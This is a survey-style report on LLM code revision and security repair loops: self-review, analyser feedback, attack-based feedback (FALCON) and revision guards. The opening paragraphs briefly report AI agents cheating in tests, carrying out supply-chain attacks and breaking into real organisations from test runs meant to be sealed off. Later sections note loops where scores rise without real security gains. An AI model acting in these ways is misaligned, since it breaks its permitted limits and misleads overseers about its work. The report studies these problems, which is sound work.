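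An out-of-scope rate therefore applies only to the kind of task and the definition of misbehaviour used to measure it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6% in the July tests, 3% in August and 6.3% in September. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of the July runs but never completed a supply-chain attack in the September runs.

How often an agent breaks into real systems also depends on how often it has the opportunity. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three break-ins at real organisations in 141,006 of its test runs, or about one in 47,000. Those runs were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, so in most of them the model probably couldn't reach a real target. A company that gives an agent open internet access can't assume its own rate will be anywhere near as low.

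## When a model revises its work without outside evidence

An agent gets new evidence each time it runs a command, but a model that only rereads its own program has just the request and the text it already wrote. Developers often ask models to revise code this way anyway, with prompts like "make this better" or "check this for security problems". The results range from clear harm to clear gains, depending largely on how good the first version was, what the model knows and how the developer words the request.

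### Ten rounds of improvements

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that did security-critical jobs, such as checking login tokens and building database queries. Static analysers and expert reviewers had found no flaws in the programs. The researchers asked GPT-4o, at a temperature of 0.7, to improve each program. They then submitted the result with a similar request, and continued for ten rounds.

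They used four kinds of request, which produced 400 programs in total. After each round, they looked for flaws with analysers and by hand.

| Request | Flaws | Critical flaws | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | Parts of the program interfering with each other (30%) |
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 | Unsafe use of memory (43%) |
| Just "improve" it | 67 | 14 | Missing checks on input (30%) |
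| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 | Faulty cryptography (21%) |

Shukla and colleagues report that the average number of flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds of revision to 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. They also report a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds.

This experiment tested unguided revision, not error feedback. Nobody told GPT-4o about a fault, and there was no known fault at the start. Some requests also made new weaknesses more likely. When the researchers asked for a faster memory function, the first revision removed its bounds checks. Requests for features led GPT-4o to add caching, stored data and password recovery to a login check, and each addition introduced a new weakness.

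Requests for better security did the least harm, but they still introduced flaws into programs that had none. GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic libraries with its own code, used outdated ciphers or added layers of protection that didn't work together.

### Whether the figures fit together

The researchers ran only one chain of revisions for each program and type of request. The overall rise in flaws is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was measured across 40 chains. But each type of request had only ten chains, so one or two unusually flawed chains could explain why requests for features produced more flaws than requests for speed.

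The totals and the averages seem to conflict. The averages imply about 1,850 flaws across all 400 programs, almost five times the 387 in the table. Both figures can be right if the 387 includes each flaw only once, however many rounds it survived. Each chain would then have introduced about ten flaws, which lasted nearly five rounds on average. Shukla and colleagues call the 387 flaws "distinct", which fits this reading, but they don't explain how they counted.

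The 37.6% figure is harder to interpret because it appears only in the abstract, without the underlying counts. It can't be an increase over the original programs, which had no known flaws, so the baseline is probably the first round. The total number of flaws more than doubled over roughly the same period, so critical flaws would have increased much more slowly than the rest.

Programs also became more complex as they gained flaws. A 10% increase in complexity was associated with 14.3% more flaws. The analysis treated all 400 programs as independent even though each was a revision of the one before, so this result is less certain than the published margin of error suggests.

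### Starting from good code

Starting with secure programs meant that the experiment could hardly show anything but harm. Suppose that each revision removes a share f of the existing flaws and adds a new ones on average. If a program has $N_t$ flaws after round t, then

$$N_{t+1} = (1-f)N_t + a$$

The number of flaws moves towards a/f, whether it starts above or below that level. If each round removes 20% of the flaws (f = 0.2) and adds one (a = 1), the level is five. After ten rounds, a program that started with no flaws has worsened to about 4.5, while one that started with ten has improved to about 5.5.

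The experiment is good evidence against repeatedly revising code that is already secure, but it doesn't show that a review would make a typical flawed draft worse. Shukla and colleagues recommend no more than three rounds without human review. Their averages don't support three as a threshold, though, because flaws had already appeared in the first rounds.

### A self-review instruction at IOActive

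Flood's study for IOActive started from ordinary requests instead of secure programs. It tested nine models with six levels of security instruction. Level 4 gave examples of secure and insecure code, and level 5 asked the model to review and fix its own output. The table shows average security scores, calculated from the results for each model.

| Models | No security instruction | Secure-coding examples | Self-review |
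|---|---|---|---|
| Two from Anthropic | 55.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Two from OpenAI | 55.5% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Five run locally | 58.1% | 57.4% | 55.6% |
| All nine | 57.0% | 58.5% | 57.0% |

The examples raised the overall average by about 1.5 points, but the gain disappeared at the self-review level. OpenAI's models lost most of their improvement, while Anthropic's kept theirs.

The difference between the last two columns is weak evidence about self-review. Seven of the nine models scored lower with self-review than with examples, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Flood also describes level 5 as including comprehensive security specifications, so the review may not have been the only change. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.4% with self-review, almost the same as with the short "write secure code" instruction, so any mention of security may have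 been enough to produce its gain.

### Why a model misses its own mistakes

As the XML parser example showed, a model's own judgement limits what self-review can find. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar conclusion, that a model can correct itself only as well as its information about its own uncertainty allows.

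Models also overlook errors in their own work that they can recognise in other text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors to models as their own work or as outside input. The average "blind spot" rate, a measure of how much worse models did when the errors were presented as their own, was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning.

When the errors came from outside, the models also used more words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "But" or "However", with an increase of 179.5% on one set of problems. Forcing such a word into the answer made the models more likely to correct themselves, which suggests that they were already able to fix many of the errors.

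Reviewing work in a new conversation might reduce the blind spot by removing the text that marks the work as the model's own. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 samples of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The F1 score was 28.6% for a review in a new conversation, 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation, and 21.7% for a second review there. The first two scores are too close to show a difference.

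Song's test is weak evidence for starting a new conversation. Song first reported that doing so beat a single self-review, then withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified. The other records also lack the model's raw answers. Every method found less than 30% of the planted errors on average, and because Song planted them, the test is a poor measure of how well these methods would catch Claude's own mistakes.

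### When a question changes the answer

Asking a model to check its answer can also suggest that the answer is wrong. *Ask Again, Then Fail* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when ChatGPT was asked "Are you sure?" after answering a question correctly, its accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by about 45 percentage points. If a security analyst asks the same question after a model correctly judges a login harmless, the model could change its answer and raise a false alarm.

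The researchers followed up only on correct answers, so accuracy could only fall. In practice, a review can also correct mistakes. If a share A of the first answers is right, and a review corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)c - Ab$$

Suppose a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. The review raises accuracy by 9 points if 60% of the first answers were right, but lowers it by 1.5 points if 90% were. A more accurate model therefore needs a more careful review, because more of its answers are right and could be made wrong.

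The wording of the review prompt affects both shares. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) compared neutral prompts, which asked a model to verify the answer, with prompts that told it to "find problems". The tests used six sets of general-knowledge, logic and maths questions and a temperature of zero.

| Model | Accuracy before review | After "find problems" | After a neutral review |
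|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |

In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field, then changed its answer to a tropical forest after the prompt to find problems. The neutral prompts avoided most such errors, but their gains were only 0.6 to 1.1 points on average.

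The prompt "Find the vulnerabilities in this code" also implies that something is wrong. A developer could instead ask whether the code has any vulnerabilities and say that "none" is an acceptable answer. The 2024 results support trying this, although Liu and colleagues didn't test code or security questions.

### Temperature during self-correction

Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 got worse at correcting itself as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 hardly changed. They attribute this to GPT-3.5 usually giving its verdict before its reasons, so that the verdict depended on an uncertain choice of token, whereas GPT-4 gave its reasons first, which left little uncertainty in the choice of verdict.

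If a model has a probability α of approving its answer at a temperature of 1, the probability at temperature T is

$$p = \frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T}+(1-\alpha)^{1/T}}$$

When α is 0.7, the model approves the answer 84% of the time at T = 0.5, and the approval rate approaches 100% as T approaches zero. As with writing code, a low temperature therefore helps only if the model's preferred choice is usually correct.

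Xie and colleagues earlier found no consistent benefit from changing the temperature. ChatGPT lost about 70% of its correct StrategyQA answers at temperatures of both 0 and 1. Google's PaLM 2 lost 61% at 0, 6% at 0.4 and 28% at 1. All these models are old, and neither study settles how temperature affects self-review in current ones. Asking for reasons before the verdict is a sensible precaution at any temperature.

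### How earlier errors lead to new ones

A model that revises its work usually keeps the earlier version in its context, including any mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether such mistakes lead to further mistakes. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories with a chosen share of errors.

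The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors still lowered their accuracy, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect after an error-free history. Asking models to verify their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting earlier turns reduced it.

This effect makes further errors more likely after the first one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps. It makes one error on average and has a 37% chance of making none. If the chance of an error at each step rises to 5% after the first error, the chance of an error-free run stays at 37%, but the average number of errors rises to about 2.5.

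Reasoning made a large difference. Qwen3 models that worked through each step before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. But a security agent often can't ignore its earlier conclusions. If it wrongly decides that a server is clean, it may leave that server out of the rest of the investigation.

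Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic agent tests, including online shopping tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, an October 2026 paper that used the same Qwen3 model family, found that the models could keep a simple counter accurate where the running total had failed. The counter only rose by one each time, so the difficulty of each step seems to matter as well as the length of the task.

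The same effect could have contributed to the rising number of flaws in the ten-round coding experiment, because each revision started from code that might already contain a flaw. Shukla and colleagues didn't test this, but they could have repaired the known flaws in some chains before the next round and compared the new flaws that followed with those in unrepaired chains.

### When self-review helps

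The main argument for self-review is that models often have more security knowledge than their first drafts show. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models could identify vulnerabilities in code they had written. Some programs included a comment warning that the code was highly insecure. In such cases, the model needs only a request that makes security part of the task.

Capable models can gain a lot from revising their work without outside evidence, but some models do worse. Lunghi and colleagues tested Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own output. Its effect on the functional-and-secure rate ranged from a gain of 11.0 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash to a loss of 9.1 points for the older Qwen2.5-72B, whose revisions often broke working programs.

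A model can also consider security before it writes anything. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) studied this by having models generate their own hints about possible vulnerabilities. For a function that deletes an image, a useful hint would be to check that the requested file is inside the image folder. Lunghi and colleagues cite a finding that such hints help only models that follow instructions well.

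*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that self-generated hints can reduce vulnerabilities but often contain irrelevant or wrong information. It also describes a study in which GPT-4o frequently added flaws to safe code while trying to fix its own bugs. This supports the main finding of the ten-round experiment, although both studies used the same model.

Self-review is therefore most promising when the first draft is likely to have flaws, the model can detect them and the prompt allows it to leave good code unchanged. There is still little evidence on recent reasoning models. None of these studies repeated the ten-round experiment with such a model, so the rate at which these models would add flaws to secure code is unknown.

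Developers can limit the harm by rejecting revisions that make the code worse. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that finalizes its tests before it writes the program. It accepts a repair only if the functional or security score rises and neither falls. This rule would bring the number of new flaws in the formula close to zero, but only for flaws that the tests can detect.

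## When tools and test runs tell the model what is wrong

External feedback can reveal flaws that a model misses in its own review. *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri et al., 2026) measured how well four older open-weight models could find faults and how well they could fix them. The models wrote solutions to 100 short C tasks. When asked whether a program contained a named type of vulnerability, Llama 3 70B recognised only 5 of 25 real cases. Gemma 7B recognised 23, but only because it answered yes to most questions.

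The models did better when the prompt contained a failed test or an alert from Infer, Meta's static analyser. With up to six attempts per program, Llama 3 70B repaired 92 of 155 incorrect programs, or 59%. Feedback helped Gemma less, and it repaired only 13% of the incorrect programs. Dolcetti and colleagues report a success rate of 89% for vulnerabilities, but Infer had found problems in only 28 programs. The same tests provided the feedback on incorrect programs and determined whether a repair succeeded, so a model could succeed by handling only the cases in those tests.

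### One round of a repair loop

In the XML parser example, if the model leaves out `resolve_entities=False`, the software running the loop adds the analyser's alert to the prompt. The model then writes a new version, and the analyser checks it. The loop ends when the analyser raises no alerts or after a fixed number of rounds, often five or six.

The loop can fail during analysis or revision. If the analyser misses the flaw, the loop ends immediately and the developer gets a vulnerable program with a clean report. If the analyser raises a false alarm, the model changes code that was already safe. The revision can also fail after a correct alert, for example by removing the flaw along with something the program needs.

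The balance between these errors determines whether the loop helps. Let A be the share of programs that already work and are secure. The check flags a share r of the other programs, and revision makes a share c of those both working and secure. It also flags a share f of the good programs, and revision spoils a share b of those. After one round,

$$\text{change in the functional-and-secure rate} = (1-A)rc - Afb$$

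The self-review formula in the previous section is the special case where the model reviews every program, so r and f are both 1.

Suppose half of a model's programs are good, meaning both functional and secure, before a check runs. The check flags 80% of the bad programs, and the model repairs half of those. The check also flags half of the good programs, and the model spoils a fifth of those. The share of good programs then rises by 15 percentage points. If the check flagged only 5% of the bad programs and none of the good ones, the share would rise by about 1 point. If the check flagged programs at the original rates but the model spoiled every good program flagged, the share would fall by 5 points. Experiments have produced all three kinds of result.

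### Sending alerts while the model is writing

Lunghi and colleagues tested feedback from static analysers on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, all at temperature zero. The two larger models ran on hosted services, so the researchers averaged three runs of each to allow for varying outputs.

Their main method, called Steering, runs Semgrep on the code after each new line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue from there. If the same alert comes back, the model starts writing the program again from the beginning. A variant called Comment puts the alert into the code as a comment instead. The researchers compared both with Self-Refine, which uses no analyser, and with FDSP, an earlier method that waits until the program is complete,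 then has the model propose several fixes for the analyser's report and tries each one.

The three benchmarks differ in how well an analyser suits them. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because analysers raise alerts on typical solutions. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks whose solutions rarely trigger alerts. The 84 tasks taken from BaxBench require the model to write web servers, which are then attacked while they run. The table shows how often DeepSeek's code was both functional and secure.

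| Method | RiskyPy | BaxBench | SecEvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 38.9% | 31.4% |
| Steering | 64.4% | 28.6% | 34.8% |
| Comment | 45.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 37.7% | 31.2% |

On RiskyPy, steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs judged secure from 54.3% to 77.6%, but it lowered the share that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%.

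The analyser may not have been responsible for much of this gain. Self-Refine did almost as well without one, and the 0.9-point gap between it and Steering amounts to two programs out of 219. Steering's clearer advantage was that it produced fewer tokens, 1.7 times as many as writing the program once, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine. However, running the analyser after every line and restarting the model took time, so Steering took 9.6 times as long as a single attempt, compared with 8 times for FDSP.

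RiskyPy is also the only one of the three benchmarks on which any method produced a statistically significant gain, and the only one without security tests. Instead, a language model, GPT-5.1, reads each program and decides whether it is secure. Lunghi and colleagues checked this judge against two experts on 50 programs. It agreed with one on 74% and the other on 72%, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%. The judge is therefore about as consistent as a person, but a gain measured this way is less certain than one measured by running attacks.

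### Why the Qwen models didn't benefit

Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs judged secure from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. The share that both worked and were judged secure fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

The difficulty of the repair seems to explain part of this. The fix for one Semgrep alert is to replace Python's standard XML parser with a safer one, which usually means changing a line or two. Across the benchmarks, this alert interrupted DeepSeek in 99 cases. In 30 of them, the version written without feedback was insecure, while the final program was secure and worked. In two others, a working program stopped working. Qwen2.5-72B also had 99 such cases, of which nine were repaired and six were broken.

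Another rule warns about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. A program that evaluates formulas typed by a user needs a replacement for `eval`, so the model has to redesign part of the program. DeepSeek repaired 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B repaired 2 of 63 and broke 23.

Model size made little difference within the Qwen family, where the 14-billion-parameter version performed similarly to the 72-billion-parameter one. But DeepSeek is newer, larger and from another developer, so we can't tell from comparing it with Qwen which of these differences matters. Lunghi and colleagues recommend using analyser feedback only with capable models and only for rules that have a simple, local fix. The results support the advice about models fairly well, but the advice about rules is based on only the six rules that fired often enough to study.

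### Flaws that never trigger an alert

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers could hardly help because they missed almost every flaw. Across three runs without feedback, DeepSeek wrote 347 working programs, of which 215 failed a security test. Semgrep and another analyser, Bandit, flagged only nine of those. They flagged about 5% of the insecure programs from the Qwen models. Many of the flaws, like the missing authorisation check in the earlier invoice example, have no pattern that a rule could match.

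If the model had perfectly repaired all nine flagged programs, its functional-and-secure rate would have risen by about 2 points. Steering's measured gain was larger, at just over 3 points, and wasn't statistically significant, so part of it was probably chance.

On RiskyPy, the published rates imply that the analysers flagged 94% of DeepSeek's insecure working programs and 86% of its secure ones, so an alert was weak evidence that a program was insecure. Steering still helped, probably because DeepSeek could often respond to a false alarm without damaging the program.

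### Following an alert that contradicts the task

The losses on BaxBench came mostly from one mistaken alert. Each task requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0, which lets it accept connections from other machines. The test software needs this because it contacts the server from outside its container. A Semgrep rule warns against this setting because it can expose a server that should be private. Models that follow the alert usually switch to an address that only the same machine can reach, so users can't connect to the application.

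The Steering prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. The alert appeared in 83 cases where the version written without feedback had worked, and the models still removed the required setting in 79 of them. Two of the three models never kept it. FDSP did more damage, leaving 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications working, compared with 65.9% without feedback.

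A security score alone would not have shown this failure, because attacks can't reach a server that accepts no outside connections. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that an attack broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share of applications that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

Models don't follow every mistaken alert. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program that fetches a web address supplied by the user, and Semgrep flags that too. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of those cases. It's unclear why it did so more often than with the alert about network addresses.

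A developer can ignore a false alarm and leave working code alone, but a model that acts on nearly every alert may change that code, so someone needs to remove the false alarms first. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts about behaviour that the specification requires, because telling the model to ignore them didn't work. For example, a team that knows its server must accept outside connections can switch off the rule that flags them before starting the loop. They also suggest letting the model contest an alert by citing the specification, but they haven't tested this.

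### Four kinds of feedback in the same loop

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the source of feedback matters in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They built FALCON, a system that attacks a program and reports what happened. In October 2026 they compared it with three other sources of feedback, using the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a loop of up to five rounds. The programs came from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five languages with tests for function and security. Neither the model nor the feedback sources had access to those tests.

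Each source also produced its own count of secure programs after every round. The table compares the gain measured by that count with the gain on the held-out tests, both in percentage points. The last column gives the held-out gain as a number of programs.

| Source of feedback | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Change in good programs, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed attacks (FALCON) | 33.3 | 25.2 | +30 |
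| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 | +8 |
| A model judging the source code | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests written by a model | 11.8 | −1.7 | −2 |

FALCON raised the held-out score from 61.3% to 86.6%. Of the 30 additional programs that passed, 24 did so by the second round. All four loops allowed the same number of attempts, so extra attempts alone can't explain FALCON's lead. The last two rows differ by two programs, which is too small a difference to rank them.

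With the model judge, the number of good programs rose by six in Python between the first and last rounds but fell by four in C++ and two in Go, for a net change of zero. These changes are small, but they suggest that a judge might help in one language and do harm in another.

### How FALCON tests a program

FALCON divides the work between an attacker, which is a language model, and a verifier. The attacker writes short scripts that call the program with malicious input and record the result, without stating what the correct result should be. The model-written tests in the comparison had to state the correct result, and a test that stated a wrong one would lead the model to change correct code.

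For the XML parser, an attack script could create a file containing an unusual phrase, then pass the parser a document with an entity that points to the file. If the phrase appears in the parser's output, the parser has read a file it shouldn't have. If the parser rejects the document or doesn't expand the entity, that attack has failed.

A badly written script could produce the same evidence by itself, for instance by opening the file and printing the phrase. To catch such scripts, FALCON's faithfulness check first rejects any that replace the function under attack or perform the dangerous operation themselves. After running the others, it examines the execution record to confirm that the function ran and caused the result. In tests with coding agents, the check rejected 11.4% of 24,515 scripts. If no script passes, FALCON reports that it has no evidence instead of calling the program secure.

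The verifier then looks for a crash or one of 21 visible signs of a successful attack, such as a planted phrase in the output or an attacker's text inside a system command. A language model judges only the cases these rules can't settle. If an attack succeeded, the coding model receives the malicious input, the record of what happened and the reason it counts as a violation.

Reading a record of what happened is easier than predicting behaviour from source code. In a separate test of known attacks, GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict 88% of the time from execution records and 61% of the time from source code. CodeQL was right 57% of the time. FALCON's fixed rules alone reached 97.5%. Le and colleagues say they wrote the rules from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses without consulting the benchmark's tests, but the rules evidently suit the flaws the benchmark covers.

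That accuracy applies only once someone has found a suitable attack. In another test, GPT-5.4 attacked programs it had written itself. It found a violation in 20% of tasks with one attack script per task, and in 40% with about 15. A program that survives one set of attacks may therefore still contain a flaw that a larger set would expose.

### Progress that held-out tests don't confirm

Both studies show why a developer shouldn't measure improvement with the tool that supplied the feedback. Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, testing Steering, Comment and two versions of FDSP with each of the three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 by the analysers' count, but the independent judge's results showed a significant gain in only two, both with DeepSeek. The average gain was 30.5 points by the analysers' count and 0.4 points by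 the judge's.

False alarms account for a large part of the gap. Before any feedback, only 10% of DeepSeek's programs worked and had no alerts, although the judge rated 52.5% as both working and secure. Clearing an alert from a program that was already secure improves the analysers' figure without making it safer. In roughly a tenth of the RiskyPy cases in which an alert had interrupted Steering, the alert disappeared but the program was still insecure.

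Randomness in the check can also look like progress. Suppose that every program is flawed, the revisions fix nothing, and a model judge misses a flaw 30% of the time, independently in each round. The judge will clear 30% of the programs in the first round. Each program leaves the loop once it is cleared, so the reported score will rise to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) by the fifth round, although the programs are as vulnerable as before.

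In practice a judge tends to miss the same flaws each time, so the effect should be smaller. But a 30% miss rate is realistic. In the accuracy test by Le and colleagues, models that judged source code missed 27% to 30% of the violations and raised false alarms on 37% to 51% of the safe cases. These errors could explain why the judge in the repair loop reported a gain of 16 points when the held-out score didn't change.

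The reported gain is sometimes too low. CodeQL reported a gain of 5.0 points, when the real gain was 6.7. FALCON's reported gain was about 8 points too high, even though its real gain was by far the largest. The size and direction of the error depend on the source, so a developer can't correct for it without a held-out test.

The gap also appeared when Le and colleagues used security scores to train models instead of putting feedback in the prompt. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on a static analyser's score in one experiment and on a learned security score in another. In both, the training score kept rising after the held-out score had begun to fall. The held-out score reached 39% with the analyser's score and 29% with the learned score, compared with 49% when FALCON supplied the training score.

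### Smaller gains inside coding agents

FALCON helped less when Le and colleagues put it inside agents that edit whole software projects. They tested it on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks, with four models and three agent programs: SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code. Before accepting a change, FALCON attacked the functions the agent had edited and sent any violation back to the agent, for up to five rounds. The table shows the share of tasks that passed the security tests, averaged over the three agent programs.

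| Model | Without FALCON | With FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.8% | 24.9% |

All four models improved by 3 to 5 points, and the share of tasks that passed the functional tests also rose slightly. About three quarters of the tasks still failed on security even for the best combination of model and feedback in the table. DeepSeek with FALCON passed the functional tests in 83% of tasks, so most of its remaining failures were in security.

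The tasks are much harder than those in CWEval. A reference solution changes 172 lines on average, compared with 10 in CWEval, and the tasks cover 77 types of weakness instead of 31. An attack on one edited function may also miss a flaw that depends on several parts of the project. The study doesn't separate these causes.

The choice of agent program made a bigger difference than the feedback. Without FALCON, GPT-5.4 passed the security tests in 14.5% of tasks with Claude Code and 28.5% with OpenCode. FALCON raised GPT-5.4's score with all three agent programs, but a team could gain more by comparing programs than by adding a repair loop to the one it already has.

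### Blocking revisions that remove protections

The previous section suggested rejecting revisions that make the code worse. This is also useful when a developer asks for new features or faster code and nobody has reported a fault. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studied such requests over ten rounds of revision, starting with programs that had their defences in place. Even with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Semgrep detected more serious flaws at the end than at the start in 4% to 11% of the revision chains.

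The obvious remedy is to run Semgrep after each round and reject any revision that adds a serious alert. The study compared this with other protections, using GPT-5-Nano. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the programs before and after the ten rounds and counted security problems that Semgrep can't detect. The table gives the share of chains that got worse by each measure.

| Protection | Worse according to Semgrep | Worse according to the reviewing model |
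|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Reject new Semgrep alerts | 0% | 20.8% |
| Reject failed functional tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject both | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

A system that rejects every new serious alert can't end up with more of them, so the zeros in the first column are guaranteed and are not evidence that the programs stayed secure.

In one example that Semgrep missed, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The database queries still used a safe format, so no rule matched, but the program had lost a layer of defence. In another case, a user asked for an administrator shortcut and the model wrote a route that skipped the permission check.

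The full system lists such protections before each revision. It searches for functions with names like `validate` or `sanitize`, follows the paths from user input to dangerous operations, and records permission checks. It accepts a revision only if the functional tests pass, Semgrep reports no new serious flaw, the change isn't too large, and the most important protections are still there. If it rejects a revision, it gives the model the reasons and another attempt.

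Chen and colleagues argue that checking with Semgrep alone made the hidden problems worse, perhaps because clean scans led the model to make larger changes. The evidence for this is weak. If each method ran on 96 chains, which fits the published percentages, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% about 18% of the time. It would produce one as large as the fall from 12.5% to 2.1% with the full system only about 1% of the time.

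The second column also depends on a model reading source code, which the FALCON study found to be an unreliable way to judge security. Comparing two versions of the same program should cancel some of the model's errors, but running attacks on the final programs would have been a stronger test.

The researchers also tested the system with and without the explanations. The explanations made no difference to security as measured by Semgrep, because the rules for accepting a revision had already prevented any decline. But they raised the share of retries that succeeded after a rejection from 23% to 53%, and the share of requested changes the system completed from 66% to 77%. Even with the explanations, nearly a quarter of the requests ended with the old code unchanged, which a team would have to weigh against the added protection.

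### Feedback or just another attempt

A repair loop gives the model extra attempts as well as information, so some of its repairs might have succeeded without the feedback.

*Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) gives figures for roughly estimating how much error feedback adds. The study used three versions of a course-management web application, written in Python, JavaScript and PHP, with 26 failing security tests between them. ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each tried to fix every failure. If the first repair didn't work, the model received the result and tried once more.

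Across both models, the first attempt fixed 16 of 52 cases (31%) without breaking a functional test. Of the remaining 36 cases, 21 (58%) succeeded on the second attempt, even though these were presumably the harder ones, bringing the total to 37 (71%). If the second attempt had had the same 31% chance of success as the first, the total would have been about 52%. The second attempts also broke three functional tests that had passed before.

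The improvement can't all be due to the test result, because the second prompt often included source files that the model didn't have the first time. None of ChatGPT-5's seven Python repairs worked at first and four worked on the second attempt, but either the test result or the added files could explain that gain. The model also saw the security test used to score its repair, so it could have blocked that one attack and left the code open to a similar one.

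A fairer comparison would give some models the extra files and a second attempt without telling them how the first one failed, then score every repair with attacks the models hadn't seen.

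## Sampling several actions and abstaining when they disagree

Feedback can be slow and expensive in incident response, where testing an action may mean rebuilding part of a network. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a method that uses feedback only when the model's output seems uncertain. The model proposes several actions and predicts how each would turn out. The system picks an action if the predictions agree. Otherwise it abstains, tries one action in a simulated copy of the network (a "digital twin"), adds the result to the prompt and has the model propose new actions. Majority voting also compares several samples, but it rarely abstains.

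### The decision rule

At stage t of an incident, the model proposes a set $A_t$ of N candidate actions. For each candidate i, it also predicts $T^i_{t+1}$, the time needed to finish the recovery after taking that action. Hammar and colleagues measure this time as a number of further actions, not in minutes. If $\bar T_{t+1}$ is the average of the N predictions, the consistency score is

$$\lambda(A_t) = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(T^i_{t+1}-\bar T_{t+1}\right)^2\right)$$

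The score is 1 when all the predictions are the same, and it approaches 0 as they spread apart. The constant β determines how quickly it falls. The decision rule, $\pi_\gamma$, compares the score with a threshold γ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_\gamma(A_t) = \begin{cases} \text{abstain} & \text{if } \lambda(A_t) \le \gamma \\ \text{take the action with the smallest } T^i_{t+1} & \text{if } \lambda(A_t) > \gamma \end{cases}$$

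The experiments used three candidates, with β and γ both at 0.9. With these strict settings, the system acts only if the standard deviation of the three predictions is below about a third of an action. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three have to be identical, since even two predictions of 10 and one of 11 score only 0.82.

The score compares the predicted times, not the actions. Three different actions count as consistent if the model predicts the same remaining time after each, even if all three are useless. The system also abstains when one action has a much shorter predicted time than the others. For example, predictions of 5, 8 and 8 score 0.17.

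### One incident from start to finish

Hammar and colleagues illustrate the score with a suspected SQL injection attack, using the first three candidates below. The second round is an invented continuation.

| Round | Candidate action | Predicted further actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate the database server | 10 |
| 1 | Block the attacker's address | 12 |
| 1 | Update the firewall rules | 11 |
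| 2 | Take the vulnerable search page offline | 8 |
| 2 | Filter the input to the search page | 8.3 |
| 2 | Block the address and filter the input | 8.3 |

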